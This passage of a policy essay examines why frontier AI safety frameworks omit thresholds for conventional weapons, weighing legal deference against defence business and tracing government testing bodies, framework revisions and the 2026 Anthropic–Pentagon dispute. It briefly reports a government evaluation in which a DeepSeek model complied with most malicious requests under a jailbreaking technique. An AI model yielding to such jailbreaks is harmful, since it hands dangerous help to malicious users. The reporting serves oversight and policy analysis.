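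SB 53 contains the best textual support for the sovereignty argument, since its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. California's legislators evidently did not want to use a state AI safety law to second-guess the Pentagon. Their exception is short and covers only one actor, so the definition still applies to everyone else. A company could write a similar exception into its framework.

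Neither list can explain why the first frameworks left out conventional weapons, because both appeared roughly two years later and largely follow categories that developers already used. They better explain why the gap has persisted, since a compliance team that has covered the risks in the code and the statute has little legal reason to add another.

### What the US taskforce has tested

The strongest sign that a government claims this subject for itself is a taskforce that the US AI Safety Institute set up in November 2024, called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). The institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was then the government's main body for testing advanced models. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists "conventional military capabilities" among the areas to test,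 alongside nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber risks. The first members included the Defense Department, the National Security Agency, and the Energy Department with ten of its laboratories. They were to develop new tests and benchmarks, assess risks jointly, and carry out exercises in which testers try to make models do harm.

A developer could reasonably have concluded that officials with access to military secrets were taking over the testing. The results published since then give little sign that they did. The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which NIST published that September, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. It covered performance, cost, security, censorship and adoption, and found that the most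 secure DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique. NIST's published results for another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, cover hacking, software engineering, scientific knowledge and mathematics. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) covers nearly the same fields and adds abstract reasoning.

None of these reports gives results for targeting or missile design, though either would have been an obvious subject for reports partly meant to compare China with the United States. Anthropic, a private company, has since published drone scores for a Chinese model in the Kimi family.

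CAISI's published priorities also no longer name conventional weapons, which were a named testing area in 2024. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed the centre's focus areas as spreading American AI at home and abroad, tracking competition with China, and securing American systems and protecting them from adversaries. The centre has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In its new mission statement, NIST tells it to focus its unclassified evaluations on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The words "such as" leave room for other risks, which could include conventional weapons.

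Classified work could look very different. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 that let the government evaluate models before release and allow testing in classified settings. Developers often provide versions with reduced safeguards or none, and experts from the TRAINS agencies can take part. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, and only a few had led to public reports. Some of the unpublished evaluations may well have included military tasks. The announcement names no weapons domain, so a company without inside knowledge would have had no way to tell whether the government was testing models for weapons capabilities.

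The centre is also small and unsettled. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre had no permanent leader, and its staff had recently been asked to report informally to the White House. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had reported a plan to move three senior officials there.

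In June, the administration told the centre to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models, according to *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026). The Associated Press wrote in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. The halt was evidently incomplete, because NIST has posted an item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model from August, and is taking comments until February 2027 on a draft guide to evaluating AI-driven uplift. The guide could eventually help anyone who wants to measure military uplift, whether or not the government does.

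### The threshold the government did set

In 2026 the US government decided to create its own capability threshold for hacking. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, gives officials 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' cyber abilities. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Under the order, these provisions may not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing.

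The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if large developers decline to take part or if officials define covered models too narrowly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges whether models meet it, with no outside experts to catch errors. The public can't check for errors either. The White House completed the voluntary framework by early August, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026), but still had not published it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that officials declined to hand over key documents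 after a records lawsuit.

This episode is stronger evidence against the legal explanation than for it. The government has asserted authority over AI's cyber abilities far more firmly than it ever has over conventional weapons. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration even required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities. Yet in September, after the government had finished its framework, OpenAI still applied its own cyber threshold to Astra. Government and company thresholds can evidently cover the same ability, so the government's weaker claim to conventional weapons shouldn't prevent a company from measuring its models' abilities in that area.

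The government's claim to go first also does not imply that others are barred from testing. Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that in September the White House wanted to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before British government testers saw them, "because they're American companies". This is plainly a claim of national authority over testing, but it concerns which government examines a model first, and the developer has normally run its own tests by then.

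### Whose uplift the law leaves open

Sovereignty is a good reason for an American company not to cap what its models do for the American armed forces. Elected officials answer for those forces, and they want more capability. The Congressional Research Service describes a presidential memorandum of June 2026 that directs officials to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". The memorandum also requires that the systems they adopt be reliable, controllable and lawful, but these conditions concern how a system behaves and do not limit how much it may help. A developer that capped military uplift would be contradicting its own government's policy.

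Very little of this applies to criminals. Governments already forbid private citizens to build bombs to kill people. American law forbids teaching someone to make an explosive if the teacher knows that the student plans to use it in a violent federal crime, and the same provision covers weapons of mass destruction. The legal definition of such weapons is also much wider than the frameworks' definition, since it includes ordinary bombs and grenades. In 2015 a jury convicted Dzhokhar Tsarnaev of using weapons of mass destruction at the Boston Marathon, where he and his brother set off pressure-cooker bombs. A threshold for homemade bombs would support existing law just as a threshold for nerve agents does.

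Much the same applies to armed groups. It is a federal crime to knowingly give expert advice to an organisation that the United States has listed as a foreign terrorist group, whatever weapon the advice concerns. A developer could measure how much its model helps a militia build attack drones without taking sides in a civil war, and if the militia is a listed group, the government has already taken a side.

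Foreign states are the harder case, because most of them may lawfully arm themselves. A company in San Francisco has no obvious authority to decide that Poland may have better missiles but Egypt may not. But its government regularly makes such decisions through export licences and embargoes, and some limits are international. The UN Security Council, for example, has demanded since 2006 that North Korea suspend its ballistic missile programme. A developer could measure its model's uplift to missile engineers and, above a set level, restrict that help to users in countries that American law allows it to serve, which would leave the decision about each country to the government.

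Anthropic has already written a threshold for help to foreign governments. Its March 2025 CBRN threshold covers help to moderately resourced state programmes, according to the policy's public change log (Anthropic, 2026). The company was therefore willing to treat such help as a catastrophic risk and to prepare stronger safeguards against it.

Existing bans explain why Anthropic began with CBRN weapons, but they don't show that the company regarded states' military programmes as outside its competence. Chemical and biological programmes are illegal almost everywhere, and most countries have promised not to build nuclear weapons, so defenders of the legal explanation can fairly argue that Anthropic was only reinforcing those bans. However, the threshold, as Anthropic summarised it, depends on a programme's resources and not on its legal status. It makes no exception for the nuclear programmes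 of India and Pakistan, which don't break the Non-Proliferation Treaty because neither country joined it.

In October 2024 Anthropic also described plans to vet partners who needed adjusted safeguards, based on their "overall trustworthiness" and how beneficial their intended use was. A company that feels able to judge a laboratory this way could rely on a government's list of approved buyers for missile work, which would require much less judgement.

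The legal explanation is therefore persuasive mainly for the armed forces of a developer's own country and those of allies its government approves. Defence business also depends on these buyers. Deference to elected government and the hope of a contract would both lead a company to leave the limits on military uplift to the Pentagon, which is its customer as well as its regulator.

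## Whether the gap follows defence business over time and across organisations

The frameworks alone can't show whether a company is deferring to the Pentagon or hoping to sell to it, but dates and comparisons between organisations can help. If defence business caused the omission, the company must have had that business, or seriously hoped for it, before it left conventional weapons out. Organisations with nothing to sell to armies should also cover conventional weapons more often than companies that sell to them.

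### The weapons category of May 2023

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed nine dangerous capabilities that developers should test for, four months before the first framework appeared. This list is probably the frameworks' common source, if they have one. Ten of the 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind, two at OpenAI and one at Anthropic. Another, Paul Christiano, had founded the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR.

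One of the nine capabilities is "weapons acquisition". A model has it if it can gain access to existing weapons systems, contribute to building new weapons, or greatly assist discoveries that make novel weapons possible. The definition is not limited to CBRN weapons. Read literally, it covers a model that designs a missile or takes control of someone else's armed drone. But the only concrete example is a bioweapon, which suggests that the definition was written with biology in mind.

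Other parts of the paper would have excluded much of the subject anyway. Shevlane and colleagues were concerned with "extreme" risks, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and a homemade bomb would do far less harm. They also counted severe disruption of the political order, such as war between states, so a model that suddenly made missiles cheap might have qualified. But they set aside risks that depend especially heavily on social and political forces, which would include most of the danger from an arms race, and harm from models that do important tasks badly, which would include a targeting system that picks the wrong people.

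By the end of 2023 the category had shrunk. OpenAI (2023) published its first framework on 18 December, with four tracked categories: cybersecurity, CBRN threats, persuasion and model autonomy. The narrower wording may come from the voluntary commitments that the White House had obtained that July from seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies promised to test for risks including biological, chemical and radiological threats, cyber capabilities and self-replication. OpenAI's framework refers to these commitments. The companies had helped to negotiate the wording, so it isn't independent of them, but a government had still endorsed a shorter list of weapons before OpenAI published its own.

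The July commitments also mentioned a model's capacity to control physical systems, which might have led to a category for drones, but OpenAI's first framework has none. "Political strategy", another of the nine capabilities listed in May 2023, has no category of its own in any of the seven large developers' frameworks, and it is hard to think of a customer who gained from its omission. Some items were evidently dropped for reasons unrelated to sales.

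### The order of events

The table covers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta.

| Date | Frameworks | Rules on military use | Defence business |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | | Google pledges not to build AI for weapons | Google decides not to renew its Project Maven contract |
| December 2022 | | | Google wins a share of a Pentagon cloud contract |
| August 2023 | | | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI agree to support a Pentagon cyber competition |
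| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic 1.0 | | |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI, first version | | |
| 10 January 2024 | | OpenAI drops its ban on "military and warfare" but keeps one on weapons | |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind 1.0 | | |
| June 2024 | | Anthropic lets selected agencies use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis | |
| 15 October 2024 | Anthropic 2.0 | | |
| November 2024 | | Meta exempts US security agencies and their contractors from its military ban | Meta names arms makers among its partners; Anthropic offers Claude to defence agencies through Palantir |
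| December 2024 | | | OpenAI and the arms maker Anduril agree to work on defences against drones |
| February 2025 | Meta, first version; Google DeepMind 2.0 | Google drops its weapons pledge | |
| March to May 2025 | Anthropic 2.1 and 2.2; OpenAI 2 | | |
| June 2025 | | | Anthropic announces models built for defence and intelligence agencies |
| 14 July 2025 | | | Pentagon awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI |
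| 22 September 2025 | Google DeepMind 3.0 | | |
| October 2025 | | Anthropic reportedly plans to allow cyber operations | |
| February to July 2026 | Anthropic 3.0 to 3.4; Meta 2; Google DeepMind 3.1; OpenAI's compliance framework | | |

The Pentagon awards of July 2025 came too late to explain the original omission. The Pentagon's digital and AI office announced awards of up to $200 million for each of four companies (CDAO, 2025). By then Anthropic's first policy was almost 22 months old, OpenAI's almost 19 and Google DeepMind's 14. The awards could have shaped those first policies only if the companies were already hoping for similar awards when they wrote them.

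There is little sign that Anthropic hoped for defence business in September 2023. Its known link with the armed forces was a competition that summer, in which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, invited teams to build AI that finds and repairs software flaws. Nine months after publishing its first safety policy, Anthropic announced exceptions to its usage policy for selected government agencies. These allowed foreign intelligence analysis, including advance warning of military activity, but kept the ban on designing or using weapons. Anthropic may have had private plans in 2023, but without evidence of them, defence business is a poor explanation for the missing conventional-weapons threshold in its first safety policy.

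OpenAI is a much better candidate. Until 10 January 2024 its usage policy prohibited "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported that the company had removed the second prohibition, 23 days after publishing its first framework. A spokesperson said OpenAI wanted to pursue "national security use cases that align with our mission" and mentioned a plan to create cybersecurity tools with DARPA. Palazzolo's *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You* pointed out that the narrower restriction could open up the lucrative defence market. OpenAI was probably already discussing the change when it finished the framework in December, so it plausibly had serious hopes of defence business when it wrote its first list.

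OpenAI had also already considered military use. Its rules had banned it, and The Intercept cites a 2022 paper, which Khlaaf wrote with OpenAI researchers, that warned specifically about the risk of military use. The threshold is therefore not missing because the idea never came up. Another innocent explanation is possible, since a threshold for military use could easily have seemed redundant to whoever drew up the list while a flat ban was in force.

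The one prospect that OpenAI named also fits the commercial explanation badly. OpenAI wanted to build cyber tools with the Pentagon's research agency, and it had just made cybersecurity a tracked category. If it had been leaving out dangers to please that customer, cybersecurity should have been the first it omitted. The order of events is consistent with a commercial motive at OpenAI, but the only evidence from the time about what the company hoped to sell counts against one.

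Google had defence business before any of the frameworks existed. EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) recounts that in 2018, after an outcry over the Pentagon AI project Maven, Google let its contract for the project end and promised not to develop weapons. But since December 2022 it has shared a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion with Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. That contract predates the May 2023 list, which Google's researchers did more than anyone to write. If one company's business shaped the template that the others copied, it was most likely Google's.

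There is still little evidence that the gap follows defence business. A contract for storage and computing power gives a company little reason to worry about testing whether its models can help design missiles. Google's weapons pledge was also in force when Google DeepMind (2024) published its first framework, which covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. Of these, only biosecurity and cybersecurity related to weapons. The framework also omitted nerve agents and nuclear weapons, so it doesn't look as if conventional weapons were left out to suit a military customer.

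Meta, by contrast, opened its models to defence users before it published a safety framework. In November 2024, it made Llama available to US defence agencies and to contractors that included Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril, as Clegg (2024) announced in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*. Deccan Herald described this as an exception to a policy that had forbidden military use. Meta's first framework followed in February 2025, and METR (2025) included it in a comparison that March. Meta gives Llama away, so it wasn't protecting licence fees, but it would benefit if American open models became the global standard, as Clegg argued they should.

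The dates therefore fit the commercial explanation better for Meta than for any of the others. But Meta's first framework covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons, and by then other developers had been publishing similar lists for over a year. A company with no interest in defence would also have left out conventional weapons if it had copied those lists.

### Revisions after the rules loosened

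The record since 2024 fits the commercial explanation better. Between January 2024 and February 2025, all four companies relaxed their rules on military use, which had been developers' main way of addressing conventional weapons. While OpenAI banned military use outright and Google promised not to build weapons, a threshold for military uplift could seem unnecessary. That reasoning was much weaker once the companies allowed military customers, and each soon had a chance to add a safeguard in place of the rules it had relaxed.

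On 4 February 2025, Google removed the weapons pledge from its AI principles, as Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reported. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has the same date. It describes the framework as a complement to Google's other safety practices, meant to enable deployment "consistent with our AI Principles", but adds nothing about conventional weapons. People at Google were well placed at that point to notice that one protection was ending and to propose another.

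In version 2.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2024) promised to update its thresholds "to consider additional risks" once a model could do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. It also promised, when testing a model against a threshold, to make a compelling case that it wasn't ignoring any way of causing harm that carried substantial risk. The next thresholds it added, in March 2025, included the one for help to state CBRN programmes, but none covered the missiles that would deliver such weapons.

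Meanwhile, Anthropic's government work was expanding. In June 2025 it announced Claude models for agencies that handle classified information, and The Washington Times (2025) reported that the company expected them to help with operational support, strategic planning and intelligence analysis. Outsiders can't easily see which restrictions still apply to these customers. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* quotes a clause that lets Anthropic tailor its restrictions by contract if it judges the safeguards adequate, and notes that the company has no mechanism for disclosing the exceptions.

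This shows commercial pressure on usage policies, not on safety frameworks. OpenAI removed its ban on military use without announcing it, and cited new national security work as a reason after The Intercept uncovered the change. None of the frameworks had a conventional-weapons threshold to remove, so the same pressure could have affected them only by preventing one from being added, which would leave no trace in a published document.

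Counting versions doesn't help much either. Before the awards of July 2025, the three award winners in the table had published eight versions of their frameworks: four by Anthropic, two by OpenAI and two by Google DeepMind. Since then they have published eight more, if one includes OpenAI's separate compliance framework. None of the sixteen has a working threshold for conventional weapons, so there is no change to compare with the timing of the awards. We should expect this if the awards made no difference, but also if the hope of military sales had been keeping the subject out from the beginning.

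Inertia alone is a less convincing explanation for the gap because other parts of the lists did change. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a new Google DeepMind threshold for harmful manipulation ten weeks after the Pentagon award. In April 2026 the company added a lower tier of capability levels in some domains to catch less extreme risks sooner. OpenAI (2026) adopted an even lower standard for severity in its compliance framework, which uses California's figure of more than 50 deaths in a single incident. Both companies were therefore willing to revise their lists and consider smaller harms, but neither added conventional weapons.

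The manipulation threshold also suggests how a domain gets onto a list. Flynn and colleagues say that the threshold builds on Google DeepMind's earlier research. Shevlane and colleagues described one of those projects in May 2023, a game in which a model must steer an unsuspecting person into saying a particular word. Manipulation thus had a research team more than two years before it had a threshold. None of these companies was publicly known to have a similar team for conventional weapons until Anthropic began its drone tests. Without a team, a domain has nobody to argue for it when the company revises its list. Commercial interest may influence which teams a company pays for, but the interests of the researchers it happens to hire also influence this.

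Meta is the only one of the four that did not receive a Pentagon award in July 2025, and the only one that has drafted part of a conventional-weapons threshold. This appears to fit the commercial explanation, but Meta had military connections too. Clegg's list of partners included Anduril, which makes military drones, and he described how Scale AI was adapting Llama to plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities. A company trying to avoid embarrassing its defence partners would not have chosen drone swarms as its first conventional weapon. However, the scenario concerns people who misuse commercial drones, so it might not trouble Anduril much.

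### Organisations with little or nothing to sell

METR's December 2025 comparison of twelve companies lists no threat model for conventional weapons at any of them. Some of these companies are far from being defence contractors. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, has no publicly known defence business. Its policy covers cyberattacks, automated AI research, models that replicate themselves, and help with biological weapons. Naver, a South Korean internet company known mainly for its search engine, covers loss of control and misuse, with biochemical weapons as its example.

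Nobody has published a careful account of what each of these firms sells, or hopes to sell, to armed forces, so Magic and Naver are not perfect controls. But they make it hard to argue that a company needs military customers to produce this kind of list.

Two of the twelve cover harms further from the usual domains. Cohere, which sells models to businesses, lists malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code. The chip maker NVIDIA also includes unlawful discrimination on a large scale. Both firms were willing to include harms well short of a catastrophe, but the ones they added are mostly those a bank or an insurer would ask about before buying. That supports a broader commercial explanation, in which companies pay attention to the dangers that worry their customers. Conventional weapons would then be missing because no buyer has asked about them, without any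 company having hidden anything.

Public bodies and researchers are a better test, since they have no product to protect.

| Body | Misuse dangers it covers | Conventional weapons |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, research agenda of 2025 | Cyber; chemical and biological science; crime; influence over people | No heading |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Criminal use of AI content; manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical weapons | No heading |
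| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, framework of 2025 | Cyberattacks; biological threats; manipulation | No category |
| China's cybersecurity standards committee, framework of 2025 | A broad range, including nuclear, biological and chemical weapons | Names missiles, without a threshold |

The UK AI Security Institute tests advanced models for the British government and sells no products. It works with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, so it could find weapons experts, yet its public agenda has no heading for conventional weapons. As part of a government, it may have its own reasons to keep military work out of public view. The International AI Safety Report organises its chapters on misuse in much the same way, though such reasons are less likely to apply to the independent experts who wrote it.

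METR sells no models, but it is of limited use as a control because its comparison describes what companies have chosen to cover. Conventional weapons are missing from it because the companies left them out, which is little evidence of METR's own view.

Two official bodies, China's national standards committee and a US taskforce, are exceptions. Version 2.0 of the committee's AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, lists the risk that extremists and terrorists could use AI to acquire knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, though it gives developers nothing to measure. The US taskforce named conventional military capabilities as a testing area in 2024. Both bodies belong to governments with very large armed forces, so closeness to the military does not seem to be enough to keep conventional weapons off a list. However, neither body sells AI models, and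 a government may be willing to discuss a danger that a company would rather not publicise.

### Who copied whom

The lists were not written independently, so the agreement among so many of them is not the strong evidence against the commercial explanation that it would otherwise be. In a footnote to version 3.1 of its framework, Google DeepMind cites METR, Anthropic, OpenAI, the Frontier Model Forum and British government guidance. Anthropic based its priorities in 2024 partly on conversations with other companies through the Frontier Model Forum. OpenAI drew on Meta for the criteria, and it credits Anthropic's policy with the idea for its reports on capabilities and safeguards.

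Several of these efforts also involved the same people. Yoshua Bengio co-wrote the May 2023 paper and chairs the International AI Safety Report. Jade Leung also co-wrote the paper, while at OpenAI, and later became chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute. Christiano later led safety work at the American institute. The paper's acknowledgements include Beth Barnes, who leads METR, and the paper drew on a one-day workshop that Leung organised with Steven Adler and Anne le Roux.

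Not everyone in the circle defends the companies. Fortune (2025) reported that Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" when it revised its framework that April. But Adler's complaint was about the testing of fine-tuned models, and other critics focused on persuasion. Even people with good reason to attack the framework looked for what OpenAI had removed, and conventional weapons had never been in it. Raman and colleagues similarly name only CBRN and cyber in their advice on testing "dual-use" capabilities.

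How much the shared origins matter is easier to see with some invented numbers. Suppose that, if the commercial explanation were true, an organisation with no military customers would still leave out conventional weapons half the time. Suppose that, if the whole field simply shared a narrow idea of AI risk, it would leave them out 95% of the time. Each independent organisation that leaves them out then favours the shared idea over the commercial explanation by a factor of

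0.95 ÷ 0.50 = 1.9

Evidence from five independent organisations would favour it by a factor of 1.9⁵, or about 25. But if all five had copied a single list, they would count as one, and the factor would be only 1.9. The real number of independent lists is probably nearer to one than to the number of documents.

Even if later lists were copied, the original could have had a commercial cause. If Google's business influenced the May 2023 list, an institute with nothing to sell could have inherited the result without knowing it. But the May 2023 list was broader than the ones that followed. Ten Google researchers put their names to a category that covers any weapon, despite any influence the company's business had on the paper.

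The non-sellers are strong evidence that an organisation can leave this gap without having defence business, but only weak evidence against the claim that defence business at one or two influential companies started it. They also don't show whether a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI would have closed the gap by now if it had no military customers, because most non-sellers don't supply the models and so have less need to close it.

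### Persuasion, nuclear weapons and cyber

Comparing domains within one company avoids some of these problems, because the authors, customers and template are the same. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework, moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a research list, and kept cybersecurity as a tracked category.

OpenAI had a possible commercial motive here that was more ordinary than a military one. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) noted that OpenAI's recent models had already reached the "medium" level for persuasion, and under the original rules the company could deploy a model only if it scored medium or below after safeguards. A score one level higher could have held back a product meant for hundreds of millions of people and worth far more than a Pentagon contract. One could also read a military motive into this, since armed forces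 run influence operations and OpenAI's first framework called the highest level of persuasion "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states".

Even this motive doesn't explain why OpenAI dropped persuasion but kept biological risk. METR records that OpenAI's o1-preview model had also reached medium for biological risk, and that OpenAI considered a later system, before safeguards, to be "on the cusp" of helping novices to create known biological threats. Biology was therefore at least as close to blocking a release as persuasion was. The company's stated reason, that persuasion doesn't fit its definition of severe harm, explains the difference better. Convenience may still have been part of the motive, since OpenAI could have put persuasion on the research list and didn't.

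OpenAI gave fuller reasons for dropping its nuclear threshold. It said that the expertise needed to build a working weapon is classified, that fissile material is hard to get, and that nobody can study the problem fully without access to secrets. It promised to keep blocking dangerous requests and to consult the US government if a model ever became capable of giving real help. Keeping the threshold would have cost OpenAI very little in sales, even though it had agreed in January 2025 to supply its models to American national laboratories, partly for work on nuclear security. That work is about preventing nuclear war and securing weapons, and a threshold for helping someone build a bomb undetected would hardly interfere with it.

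The nuclear case shows that a threshold can be missing for reasons other than a paying customer. OpenAI withdrew a working threshold for the most destructive weapons in existence and published its reasons, which concerned measurement and physical difficulty. It could in principle give similar reasons for missiles. Conventional weapons differ because OpenAI has never published any reasons for leaving them out and has not even put them on its research list.

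At OpenAI, the commercial explanation fits cyber least well. The Pentagon buys cyber capabilities, and OpenAI wanted to sell them from at least January 2024, yet its framework has included a cyber threshold throughout. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached the Critical level. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards. A company that avoided thresholds for anything an army might buy would not have kept one that could halt its own development.

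Anthropic's history with cyber thresholds is quite different. Its October 2024 policy had no cyber threshold, only a promise to keep assessing whether models could automate destructive attacks. Anthropic said it didn't yet know where a threshold should be, and that the defensive value of the same abilities might make stronger safeguards unnecessary. A year later, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that Anthropic planned to let customers such as the Defense Department conduct cyber operations with its government models, as long as a human remained involved. Those customers had previously used Claude only for tasks such as analysing threats. Anthropic rewrote its policy four months later, and the current table of thresholds has no row for cyberattacks.

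Anthropic dropped cyber risks from its list of dangers at about the time cyber capabilities became something to sell, as the commercial explanation predicts when a domain becomes costly to cover. However, the report of Anthropic's plans relied on a single unnamed source. Anthropic never had a working cyber threshold, so it dropped only a commitment to assess cyber risks. The February rewrite also changed almost everything else in the policy.

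OpenAI was trying to sell the same kind of product to the same customer, yet it kept its threshold and applied it. The Pentagon's interest in cyber therefore can't explain on its own what either company did. The difference came from something inside the companies, perhaps the strength of their cyber teams or how far their managers were willing to go for a contract, and published frameworks contain very little information about that.

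## What the 2026 Pentagon dispute shows about money and safety limits

In early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over two restrictions on the use of Claude, and the lawsuits that followed made their private negotiations public. The dispute is therefore an unusually well-documented case of a developer choosing between restrictions on its model and a military contract. But it can't directly explain why frontier safety frameworks leave out conventional weapons, because it concerned a usage policy, not a capability threshold.

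### From a contract clause to a blacklist

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the facts that both sides accept. American defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company up to $200 million over two years. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than those for the public and allowed offensive cyber operations. The military terms had banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare throughout.

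The permission for cyber operations supports the October 2025 report that Anthropic planned to allow them. It also means Anthropic's military customers could already use Claude for cyberattacks when the company dropped its commitment to assess cyber risks in February 2026. This makes a commercial motive for that change somewhat more plausible, though only the timing connects the two.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform for AI tools. The Pentagon asked to be allowed to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions, but not the two bans. On 9 January Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war (as the administration now calls the defence secretary), ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. The blogger thezvi, in *A Tale of Three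 Contracts*, calls this "highly unusual language". Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, spent three months exchanging emails and draft wording with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Lin describes the private talks as consistently respectful.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

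Amodei refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that the two threats contradicted each other, because one implied that Anthropic was a security risk and the other implied that Claude was essential. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the armed forces could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. He formally designated the company a supply chain risk on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael sent Amodei revised contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but they never reached a deal.

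Accounts differ on whether the existing contracts ended at that point. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's database entry, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, records that the Pentagon cancelled them. But government lawyers later argued in Lin's court that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts, and Lin replied that this was because she had suspended the measures on 26 March. In any case, the Pentagon announced in June that it had shifted at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models (Fortune, 2026).

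### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic had to sue twice because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. It won one case and lost the other.

The first law lets the secretary exclude a supplier if "an adversary" might sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. On 27 August Lin set aside the designation under this law and ruled against the broader orders from Trump and Hegseth. She found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new model first. She concluded that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. Her ruling still allows the Pentagon to buy its AI from another supplier.

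The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under that law by two votes to one. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a report by the AI news site Bot Mutiny, quotes the opinion at length. The majority held that the law covers the risk that any person, even with good intentions, may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. It found that Anthropic poses this risk because it shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and the Pentagon can't keep using old models forever. Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that the law's other verbs, such as "sabotage", limit it to deceptive and subversive acts.

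The second designation therefore remains in force. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. That day, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (2026) that it would probably grant the request, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

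### What the rivals accepted

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes some of the contract and claims that the agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. The table compares the two companies' terms.

| | What Anthropic wanted | What OpenAI agreed |
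|---|---|---|
| General permission | Most uses, with two exceptions | "All lawful purposes", subject to the conditions below |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans, even where current law allows it | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies |
| Weapons | No fully autonomous weapons for now | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
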